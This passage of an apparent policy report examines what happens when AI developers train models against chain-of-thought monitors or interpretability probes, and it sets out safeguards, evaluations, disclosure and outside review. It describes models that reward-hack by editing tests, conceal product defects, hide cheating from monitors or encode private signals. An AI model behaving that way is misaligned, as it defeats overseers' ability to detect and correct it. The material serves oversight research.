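A misleadingly clean reading does less harm if the developer gives it little weight. Nanda does not yet trust any lie detector, and Redwood Research notes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk report on Mythos Preview. The accidental exposure of that reasoning therefore undermined few of the report's conclusions.

In the opening example, if the developer had believed that a clean result multiplied the odds by only 1.5, it would have put the risk at 6.9% instead of 1.2%. The true risk would still be 10%, but the developer would have seen that its estimate was above its 2% limit and would have needed other evidence before a release.

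Some of Anthropic's other evidence was becoming weaker. Transformer describes Anthropic's argument from continuity, that Mythos Preview would probably not consistently defy its instructions because earlier models had been in use for some time without doing so. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6. As experience with earlier models becomes a poorer guide, direct evidence about what the new model is thinking becomes more important to a developer.

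An interpretability tool may be too unreliable for a clean reading to rule out misbehavior, but a suspicious reading can still point investigators to a transcript worth checking. When Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file, for instance, researchers could compare the internal signs of concealment with the code it had injected. Even a developer that never cited a clean reading in a safety case loses such leads when the measure stops detecting these signs.

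The sceptical view therefore removes much of the immediate harm to Anthropic's release argument, but less of the harm to investigations. It is also less reassuring about OpenAI, which relies on monitoring during training and says that keeping written reasoning monitorable is a core goal of its research. Redwood Research thought the main consequence of Anthropic's error was somewhat less reason to trust the reasoning of models that were not very dangerous anyway. But it warned that the period when such failures were mostly embarrassing was ending. It wrote this before the July attack, in which agents running mostly on an unreleased research model broke into another company's servers.

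## Keeping an independent check and repairing a damaged one

A developer that trains on a probe or on written reasoning needs another way to check whether the model has improved. McGrath, who wants to use interpretability in training, accepts that this may compromise it as a test. In Goodfire's February 2026 essay, he suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another.

### Training with cheap tools and testing with expensive ones

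McGrath bases this division on computing time. A training tool runs constantly, so its benefits have to justify the computing it uses. A release test runs once, so the developer can use something slower and more thorough. He would use sparse autoencoders and similar tools in training, and keep activation oracles and interpretability agents for the test. These agents are AI systems that investigate a model themselves, with a generous time limit, and most of his optimism depends on how capable he expects them to become. He describes all such solutions as hypothetical, and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

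Tools that differ in the resources they need can still fail together. McGrath notes that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If every tool must rely on a common principle, such as superposition, there is a limit to how different the tools can be. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. If training moves a concept into a form that is not a direction, a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder may both miss it. McGrath is more hopeful about flexible tools such as activation oracles, though these can have blind spots too.

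For made-up facts, a developer could divide the work like this:

| Purpose | Tool | Source of labels | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Linear probe on a frozen copy | Language model with web search | Medicine and law |
| Deciding when to stop | Probe on a different layer | A second, unrelated language model | New questions on medicine and law |
| Release decision | Activation oracle and a sample of answers checked by hand | Human fact-checkers | History and science |

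The rows use different labels and questions as well as different tools, because two tools trained on the same faulty labels will miss the same false claims. The training team should not receive the release results while it can still adjust the model, or the release test will gradually become part of training. The main drawback is that the developer can't train on its best detector.

The developer can check whether the oracle is independent of the probe by running both on 1,000 claims that fact-checkers know to be invented. If the probe misses 300, the oracle misses 200 and their errors are independent, the oracle should miss about 60 of the probe's 300. If it misses 150 of them instead, it catches 80% of invented claims overall but only 50% of those the probe misses. The 50% matters more, because training on the probe favours claims that the probe misses.

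Training may also produce fabrications unlike any in that sample. A harder test is to train a spare copy of the model on the probe until fact-checkers find that the probe no longer works, then count how many of the remaining fabrications the oracle catches. This requires an extra training run, and a result from a small copy may not apply to a larger model. But it directly tests whether the oracle still works after the probe has failed, which a low overlap in their errors before training can't establish.

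### A new probe for the trained model

After training, the developer can label fresh answers from the trained model and fit a new probe to its activations, as Wehner and Fritz did for toxicity. The new probe can restore monitoring, and comparing it with the old probe gives some idea of what the training did.

If the old probe flagged 10% of claims as fabricated before training and flags 2% afterwards, while an accurate new probe flags 9%, the model still fabricates nearly as much as before and the old probe now misses most of it. If both probes flag about 2%, fabrication has probably fallen. If no new linear probe works, the developer needs a more flexible tool to find out whether the model has stopped representing the difference between fabricated and other claims or now encodes it differently.

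All of this depends on labels from outside the model. Refitting is hardest for concepts such as intent to deceive, which people can't look up the way they can a citation, and these are the concepts where developers most need a check. Refitting also takes more work as training makes the behaviour rarer. If 1% of claims are still invented, finding 500 examples means checking about 50,000 claims. The developer could instead ask the model to make things up, but a probe fitted to those examples may miss spontaneous fabrication.

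A new probe may not be necessary, since Goodfire's hallucination probes still worked on the trained model. Thomas Fel, who co-wrote Goodfire's later research, told Booth that the company expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly. Cleaner representations would make old and new probes more accurate, but Goodfire has tested the method from that later research only on small models.

### Comparing the model with its earlier version

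Before training on a measure, the developer can save a copy of the model as a reference. Training on the measure has not distorted this copy's readings, so auditing it gives better evidence about the model's tendencies than auditing the trained version. If the saved copy shows signs of deception, the developer should assume that the trained version may deceive too, until a held-out measure indicates otherwise.

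Running the same text through both versions can also show why a probe's score fell. In this invented example, each score is an average over many answers:

| Text | Activations from | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version's answers | Earlier version | 0.50 |
| Trained version's answers | Earlier version | 0.20 |
| Trained version's answers | Trained version | 0.05 |

The score fell by 0.45, of which 0.30 came from the model writing different text and 0.15 from different activations for the same text. The 0.15 drop may be a sign of obfuscation, but activations shift in any training, so the developer should compare it with the shift in a run that did not use the probe. The 0.30 drop may not be real improvement either, because the model may have learned to write fabrications that the probe had always missed.

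The saved version is most informative as a reference if training on the measure comes last, because later training for new skills can add bad tendencies that the saved version never had. A developer that wants to add a skill should go back to the saved version, train the skill there, save the result and repeat the training on the measure. Storage costs little, but this order is inconvenient for a company that updates its models every few weeks. Every audit also has to cover two models.

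The developer can also keep using the earlier version as a reference after release, by running it on a small sample of the trained version's jobs in a sealed environment. Sampling 1% of the jobs raises computing costs by about 1%. When the earlier version attempts something harmful, investigators can examine how the trained version handled the same job. This safeguard works only if the developer is willing to withdraw a product because of what a different, unreleased model did.

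### Repairing the task instead of the model

A monitor's alarm can also help the developer find the fault that taught the bad behaviour. The developer can then correct the task and restart from an earlier checkpoint, without adding the monitor's reading to the training objective. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already monitors written reasoning to detect reward hacking in its reasoning models and internal agents.

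Searching for the cause also lets the developer repair faulty tasks that never set off the monitor. Suppose the monitor flags cheating in 12 coding tasks, and an engineer finds that the model can edit the test file in all 12. The engineer then searches all 5,000 tasks for editable test files, finds 300, and repairs them all, including 288 that the monitor never flagged. The search relies on the tasks' code, so it works equally well whether or not the model mentioned the cheating.

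This approach takes more skilled labour than adding a penalty, and going back to a checkpoint wastes the computation done since. The approach works best when someone can describe the cause of the fault precisely. Flattery is harder to repair because it may come from small preferences spread across thousands of human ratings, with no single faulty task to correct. For such a fault, a developer may have to change how it collects ratings or accept some pressure on the measure.

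### Training a model to write informative reasoning

These safeguards try to keep a measure informative or replace it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead try to repair the chain of thought by adding a training stage that makes it more informative about the answer.

Call the prompt X, the chain of thought Z and the output O. The conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X) measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, for someone who already knows the prompt. To estimate it, the model writes n responses to the same prompt. Response i then earns the reward

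r(i) = (1/length of o(i)) × [log π(o(i) | x, z(i)) − log(average over k of π(o(i) | x, z(k)))]

The first term is high if the output is likely after its own reasoning. The second term lowers the reward if the same output is also likely, on average, after the reasoning in all n responses. Suppose a programming task has two responses, one that cheats and one that does not, and each output is a single token. If the cheating output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other response's reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If both chains of thought are vague remarks that leave the probability at 0.5, the reward is zero.

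The researchers capped this reward so that training concentrated on the least informative chains of thought. They also had to keep the model from developing a private code. For example, it could begin its reasoning with "Okay" whenever it was about to cheat and with "Right" whenever it was not, which would make the reasoning highly informative but useless to a human reader. To prevent this, they limited how far the model's outputs after a given chain of thought could differ from the original model's. "Okay" does not lead to cheating in the original model, so giving the word that meaning would use up the allowed difference.

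This reward uses no labels for bad behaviour and no verdict from a monitor. In a December 2026 summary of the paper, Bakker and Anwar say that the objective therefore avoids "training against the monitor". A chain of thought that openly plans to cheat can receive as much reward as one that plans an honest solution, so the model gets no extra reward for sounding innocent.

### Results on three degraded models

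The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately made harder to monitor. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, which they trained to reason more briefly. A language model rated its monitorability on a four-point scale by judging whether the reasoning was complete and readable. On difficult science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The original loss was also fairly small, so this is the weakest of the three tests.

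The second test used a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide this from a monitor. Its programs passed the visible tests but failed the full set 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of these cases. After the new training, the cheating rate fell to 26.6%, the monitor caught 37.4% of cases, and the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

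The third model, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, answered customers' questions for a fictional company. The researchers had trained it on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects and said that a monitor would look for concealment in its reasoning. Before the new training, the model denied defects 55.6% of the time when a product had one, and a monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. The new training reduced the denial rate to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials. The denial rate varied widely between runs. Attempts to create the same starting fault in two other models failed, so this result comes from a single model.

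Training for informative reasoning made the models more honest. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the objective can succeed. The model can keep cheating and disclose it in its reasoning, or it can switch to ordinary reasoning followed by honest work. To test this, they gave the original model, which cheated on programming tasks, chains of thought from the retrained model. It then solved 47.6% of tasks, compared with 12.0% using its own reasoning. The retrained model solved 48.2% with the same chains of thought. The original model could already turn good reasoning into correct code, so the new training mostly changed which reasoning the model wrote. A model without an honest way to do the task might not improve in this way.

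The method also helped with models that had not been degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a small monitor read a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning and predicted whether its response would be unsafe. The method raised the monitor's accuracy from 60.5% to 70.2% and a linear probe's accuracy from 71.4% to 80.2%. These figures give equal weight to safe and unsafe responses. Gains on two other benchmarks were smaller.

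### Is this also training on a measure?

This method counts as training on an interpretability measure by this report's definition, because the reward is a reading of the model's written reasoning and affects the updates. The model itself acts as the monitor, since the method uses the model's own probabilities to determine how informative the reasoning is. The researchers' claim that they need no monitor is correct if "monitor" means a separate system that looks for misbehaviour.

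The difference still matters, because this objective rewards the model for including information, while penalising suspicious reasoning rewards it for leaving information out. But the reward can no longer serve as an independent check, and the researchers rightly judged their results with other tools, such as hidden tests and separate monitors. The reward also can't detect a private code, because the model can decode it perfectly. The limit on changed outputs is the main protection against such a code.

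The objective may also add information of the wrong kind. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, divide the quantity into two parts. If Y is the property a monitor looks for, such as whether the code cheats, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Only the first part helps the monitor. A model could raise the second part by describing its variable names in great detail. It could also copy the whole answer into its reasoning, although the researchers did not observe this. A motive that doesn't affect the output adds nothing to either part, so the objective doesn't reward a model for mentioning it. The method is therefore a poor remedy for what most worried Redwood's reviewer, which is that a model would stop mentioning a misaligned goal in its reasoning.

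Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful change in how well the compressed model could control its reasoning, after accounting for length. They have not shown whether the gains last through later training, or whether the method works on faults that arise naturally in stronger models. The evidence supports using the method to repair reasoning that has become uninformative, but it doesn't justify training against a monitor with the plan of undoing the damage later.

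### How much pressure to apply

A developer can limit the damage by giving the measure a small weight λ, by using a KL penalty or a similar limit, or by stopping early. To see the effect of λ, suppose that a low reading gives the model λ more reward than a high one, and that hiding the misbehaviour lowers its reward by 0.3 on every task. Behaving well lowers its reward by 0.1 on an easy task and 0.6 on a hard one.

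With λ = 0.2, the model behaves well on the easy task because it loses less reward that way than it would to the penalty. On the hard task it misbehaves openly and incurs the penalty, so the measure still detects the misbehaviour. Raising λ to 1 changes only the hard task, where the model now hides its misbehaviour. A careful developer would therefore choose a weight that leaves some misbehaviour visible, and fix the hard tasks by other means. In practice nobody knows in advance how much reward the model would lose by hiding, and that loss may shrink during training if the model can reuse a way of hiding that it learned elsewhere.

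A KL penalty compares outputs, so it is more useful for written reasoning than for a probe. It is also fairly tolerant of rare outputs becoming common. Anwar and colleagues use a different quantity, χ² divergence, because earlier research had found it more robust. For outputs with probability q in the reference model and p in the trained one, it is

χ² = sum of (p − q)²/q

If an answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 attempts becomes one in 100, the KL divergence is about 0.036 and the χ² divergence is about 0.98. If a common answer goes from 50% to 60%, the KL divergence is about 0.020 and the χ² divergence is about 0.04. The KL penalty is therefore less than twice as large for the first change as for the second, while the χ² penalty is more than 24 times as large. This makes the χ² penalty useful when the danger is that training will make a rare, undetected fabrication common.

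The programming experiment gives some evidence on how tight such a limit should be. A larger ε allows more change. The table shows averages over three to five runs for each setting, except for the starting model, which is a single checkpoint.

| Limit ε | Cheating | Correct programs | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 38.2% | 26.6% | 4.3% |
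| 0.4 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 20.5% | 30.4% | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| 1.0 | 32.8% | 38.5% | 54.5% | 11.8% |
| No limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Looser limits let the monitor catch more cheating, but they also caused more false alarms and more erratic results. Without a limit, the model cheated least but often wrote incorrect programs. The researchers chose 0.4 based on measurements during training, before they ran the final tests, which makes the result more credible. But their reward favoured informative reasoning, so the experiment does not show which limit would keep a model from evading a penalty on suspicious reasoning.

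Early stopping works only if the developer notices when to stop. In the customer service experiment, denials reached their lowest average, 14.1%, after 500 steps and had risen to 24.5% by step 700. Over the same period, the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 85.0% to 93.1%, so a developer who followed only the monitor's performance would have kept training. The runs varied so much, however, that the rise in denials may be due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers chose step 50 after finding that further training made the reasoning much longer. A developer that uses a held-out measure to choose the stopping point has used that measure for selection, so it needs a different one for the release decision.

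### Measuring monitorability before and after training

OpenAI released much of its monitorability test suite in April 2026, so other developers can now run many of the same tests. One group of tests changes something in the prompt and measures whether a monitor can recognise the effect from the model's reasoning. In a test of deliberate underperformance, for example, the model answers a question 30 times under normal conditions and 30 times with a change meant to make it answer wrongly. If wrong answers rise from 20% to 50%, the change has raised the error rate by 30 percentage points and accounts for about 60% of the wrong answers in the second set. In other tests, the monitor answers questions about how the model reached an answer or about a property of the result.

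The suite's main score, g-mean², multiplies the share of relevant cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero. Applying this formula to the averages in the programming experiment gives 0.01 for the starting model and 0.36 for the model trained with a limit of 0.4. The model trained without a limit scores higher, at 0.44, even though it wrote correct programs less than half as often. Developers should therefore report a model's abilities alongside its monitorability.

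The score can also fall when the model has not become harder to monitor. During a frontier reinforcement learning run, OpenAI found an apparent decline in monitorability on its underperformance test. Guan and colleagues traced the decline to the test itself: the changed prompts had almost stopped affecting the model, so many of the cases the monitor seemed to miss were ordinary wrong answers. Even if a change has no real effect, random variation will make it appear to have a positive effect about half the time.

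They corrected this by splitting the answers into two parts. The first 60% determine whether the effect is large enough to count, and the remaining 40% determine the score, so a lucky result in the first part can't inflate the score. If fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, they report no score. With the correction, the test gave no reliable result after about step 600, and the decline disappeared. But with 18 answers in each group, a rise from 20% to 50% barely qualifies, so developers need many more samples to study smaller effects.

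A comparison before and after training also needs a control run that doesn't train on the measure, because ordinary reinforcement learning changes monitorability too. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that monitorability can improve without being rewarded, though training on excessively hard tasks brings negligible gains. If monitorability rises by 5 points in a run that trains on the measure and by 12 in an otherwise identical run that does not, training on the measure has probably reduced the gain by 7 points. The developer should compare the runs at similar lengths of reasoning, because a longer chain of thought can contain more of the information a monitor needs.

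## Rules, disclosure and outside review

A held-out measure is harder to keep out of training when its score would make a convenient reward and a competitor is close to releasing a model. Developers use written rules and automatic checks to keep it out. Everyone else relies on what the developer publishes, the reviewers it lets in and the law.

### Stated policies

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026) describes "a policy against directly grading CoTs while training reasoning models". A CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning. OpenAI kept the policy after finding that it had accidentally broken it when training GPT-5.4 Thinking, two smaller models and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4.

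A month earlier, OpenAI had worded its aim more loosely, as avoiding "strong optimization pressure" applied directly to chains of thought. That wording allows weak pressure. Taken literally, the May rule also allows engineers to filter transcripts by their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training recommended a more concrete step that engineers can implement, hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders.

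The May rule covers written reasoning but not activations. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that it does not train against monitors, apart from the exceptions it disclosed. That statement covers both written reasoning and activations, but it appears in a risk report on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it is closer to a description of Anthropic's practice than to a promise about future models.

A company can easily follow such rules as long as ordinary rewards work about as well. The rules become harder to follow when a rival gets better results by grading its model's reasoning, or when a probe detects a fault that no other grader can. The company can then reinterpret its own rules, and outsiders may never find out.

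### Building the rule into the training system

Both companies broke their own rules through faulty code, so a rule that engineers have to remember is not enough. It is safer to have shared code remove the model's reasoning before the training system calls any grader. The people who build individual environments then never handle the reasoning, and anyone who wants a grader to read it has to change the shared code, which colleagues can inspect.

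OpenAI appears to be moving in this direction. In a post on X reproduced by traeai, a Chinese-language news digest, the company says it is improving real-time detection of graded reasoning, safeguards against accidental grading, stress tests for monitorability, and its internal guidance and checks.

The scan that found OpenAI's errors searched past runs, after the company had released the models. Real-time detection matters because errors are easier to correct early in a run. If a team finds an exposed grader on day 2 of a 60-day training run, it can restart and lose about 3% of the schedule. If it finds the grader on day 60, it has to repeat the whole run or release a model whose reasoning may have changed. Scanning takes so few resources that companies could keep doing it under almost any competitive pressure, but a company in a close race may not be willing to repeat the run.

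Redwood Research warns that developers can accidentally put pressure on many properties they meant to hold out, including what interpretability tools measure. A scan for reasoning text in a grader's input will not detect a probe score in the reward, or an engineer who picks checkpoints by that score. A developer could cover these cases by registering every held-out measure and triggering an alarm whenever a training job calls one.

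The measures are even safer if a separate testing team holds the probe weights, labels and test questions. Even a "pass" or "fail" result helps the training team adjust the model, so the testing team should limit the number of requests and record each one.

That team also needs somebody to back it when it blocks a release. According to OpenAI's November 2026 account, a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A board committee has less reason than a training team to worry about deadlines, but it depends on the company's staff for information.

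### What the industry asked developers to publish

In their July 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results with their methods and limitations in system cards, and weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Eleven of the roughly 40 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The paper gives their personal views, so it doesn't commit any of these companies to the recommendations.

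None of the recommendations forbids training on the reasoning or asks a developer to disclose that it has done so. The paper deliberately leaves developers this freedom. It says that grading reasoning steps could plausibly improve alignment substantially, and that an unconditional promise to preserve monitorability would rule this out. In one of its examples, a developer accepts a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

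The Frontier Model Forum's norms of January 2026 have similar exceptions. The Forum advises developers to avoid training the chain of thought for anything except better outputs and actions "where appropriate", and it says other considerations may override this advice. It names commercial pressure as one force that could end the usefulness of written reasoning. Its norms cover chains of thought and model architectures, but not training on probe scores.

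The Forum does not recommend showing the reasoning to the public, because companies might then tidy it up. Korbak and colleagues took no position, but thought that users might spot problems in visible reasoning and that legal and reputational worries would push companies to make it look safe. Disclosure can therefore create the training pressure it is supposed to reveal. Publishing a monitorability score avoids most of this problem, since nobody outside the company has to read the reasoning.

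OpenAI has done much of what the paper recommends. It published its monitorability evaluations, later released much of the test suite, and promised in March 2026 to report controllability alongside monitorability in its system cards. It reported a "substantial" fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and released the model. The release is consistent with the paper, which recommends only that developers take the score into account. So far, publication has continued despite competition, but there is less evidence that a bad score will stop a release.

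When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their accidental grading, they went beyond the paper's recommendations. For future disclosures, Redwood's reviewer of OpenAI's analysis suggests a useful figure:

influence = average difference in reward with and without the reasoning / standard deviation of the reward

If access to the reasoning changes a score by 0.005 on average and scores typically vary by 0.25, the influence is 2%. A company could publish this ratio without revealing the size of its training run, but outsiders would need that size to calculate the total pressure on the reasoning.

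### Reviewers who see unpublished evidence

OpenAI shared its analysis of the accidental grading with Redwood before publication. The online post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* (2026) reports that the company also asked METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator of AI models, to review the issue. Early sharing takes little effort and delays publication by days, so a company can easily continue it under competitive pressure. But the company chooses which documents to share and when.

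METR had already done this kind of review for Anthropic. For a pilot risk report in 2025, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both organizations revised their documents. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It again read the unredacted version and commented on what Anthropic had removed. This lets readers who can't see the removed evidence learn whether an outside reviewer thinks removing it was justified.

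Less than four weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its reward code had been able to read Opus 4.6's reasoning in some training episodes. A reviewer who works from a company's report can test its argument, but is unlikely to find a fault in the training code that the company missed or did not report.

METR had closer access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies shared their most capable internal models, with the raw chains of thought, and unpublished information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, independent of any product launch. This reduces the pressure that reviewers face when they have a few days to examine a model already scheduled for release.

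Reviewers can also refuse to assess a model. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The arrangements that followed differ widely. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes Anthropic's October agreement, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out OpenAI's November terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial from before the pledges.

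| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report. OpenAI could redact it, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, with tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No prior approval, and only limited redactions |
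| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and records of interventions in training | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks, with selected models and OpenAI's alignment evaluations | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

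Anthropic's terms are the most generous of the four. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may publicly explain what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators in the lowest of the company's three tiers need Anthropic's permission to publish.

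Of OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo comes closest to checking whether an interpretability measure was used in training. One claim it will examine is that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning that no reward trained the model to work covertly against its developer. Records of interventions in training could show whether someone added a penalty on suspicious reasoning partway through a run.

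If an engineer tells Apollo that this happened, Apollo can't publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also makes access to code and logs essential.

Apollo might never hear from that engineer. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. An informal decision to use a probe score for one urgent fix might appear only there. OpenAI replied that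 no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The rule against grading reasoning is one of those practices. METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so METR may find a breach there, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the company's other runs complied.

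Goodfire's readings of activations feed back into OpenAI's development work, so they can't also serve as an independent check on the result. Another assessor would need different measures, withheld from both Goodfire and the training team.

Commercial ties can weaken a review too. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue against significant commercial relationships of this kind. All these schemes are voluntary, and so is the White House accord of September 2026, in which the leading laboratories agreed to outside auditors. Companies also worry that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals, so when competition tightens they have both a reason and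 an excuse to narrow the access.

### Legal duties

Unlike a company's own policy, a law can bind competitors at the same time. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. Its main requirement, as summarised by Aesop Academy (2026), is that large developers publish an annual framework explaining how they identify, mitigate and govern catastrophic risks. A developer could probably write such a framework without listing the inputs to its reward code.

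Much therefore depends on what a company chooses to put in its framework. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for both California and the European Union, and said its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current law. TensorFeed describes the new document as the subset of OpenAI's commitments that are legally enforceable. If a rule against grading a model's reasoning exists only as an internal practice, a regulator may be unable to enforce it.

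OpenAI's framework applies to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. A model that has learned to keep a probe's reading low could belong to the second group, provided the company recognised what the model was doing.

Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. The Next Web (2026) presents the report as a formal channel for the monitorability results that the position paper wanted in system cards. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

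A developer might penalise a probe's score in a short training run after release, leaving the model's capabilities unchanged but the probe no longer able to detect deception. With no change in capabilities to trigger a revision, the developer would have to decide for itself whether losing the measure was worth reporting.

As these accounts describe them, the Californian and European duties do not clearly require a developer to disclose that it used an interpretability measure in training. A regulator might still obtain this information by asking. Under New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, SB 315, detecting this use would depend largely on whether officials or auditors can examine reward code and training records. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its published framework will miss anything the framework leaves out.

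Federal law could close this gap. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Such requirements would apply once a model can do something dangerous, so closing the gap would require a separate provision on how the developer trained it.

Litigation tends to follow visible events, and a probe that has stopped working does not produce one by itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

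### What an outsider would need to see

An outsider who wants to confirm that a measure stayed out of training needs records of the training itself, with different records for each way the measure could have entered. The finished model's weights do not record which rewards produced them. Good monitorability scores aren't enough either, because training on the measure may have reduced monitorability only in ways the tests don't detect.

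| Possible way in | Evidence that the measure stayed out |
|---|---|
| Reward | The exact input that each grader received, in episodes the outsider picks at random |
| Loss or steering | The code and settings for the run, together with logs written while it was under way |
| Data filtering | The filter's code and inputs, including those for earlier models that supplied transcripts |
| Selection | A complete list of candidate models, their scores and the reason for dropping each one |

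How much an auditor must read to check the reward depends on how they sample episodes. An auditor sampling at random would have to read about 30,000 episodes and find no exposed reasoning to rule out, with 95% confidence, an exposure rate of 0.01% or more, the level of Anthropic's earlier error.

A fault in reward code usually affects a whole environment. Suppose a company uses 2,000 environments and one of them always passes the model's reasoning to its grader. An auditor who reads one episode from each will find the fault within 2,000 readings, even if that environment supplies only 0.01% of all episodes. To do this, the auditor needs a complete list of environments rather than a sample chosen by the company.

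Selection is harder to verify because it may leave no trace in any training run. Suppose a test catches 90% of faulty models and a company presents one model that passed. If the company tested a single faulty candidate, the chance of such a pass was 10%. If it tested ten and the test's errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass was

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

An outsider sees the same clean result in both cases. A log of every request to the testing team would show how many times the company had run the test, but only if the company could not run it anywhere else.

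METR's standard for access comes close to what this requires. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view from October that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to the codebase and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee who studies similar questions. Anthropic's agreement with METR may meet this standard. OpenAI's assessors can receive source code and training data, but each works within an agreed scope. A negative claim about a whole company needs evidence from outside any such scope.

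Even at Anthropic, the permitted redactions include certain details of model architecture. The company understandably wants to keep these from rivals, but architecture also affects how much of its reasoning a model needs to write down. Readers of METR's reports could learn that no grader had read the written reasoning, but not whether the model had been built to reason more without writing it down.

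The records also have to cover the older models whose transcripts helped to train the one under review. If a company didn't keep the reward code and grader inputs for those models, an outsider can't confirm how they were trained, however much access the company gives now.
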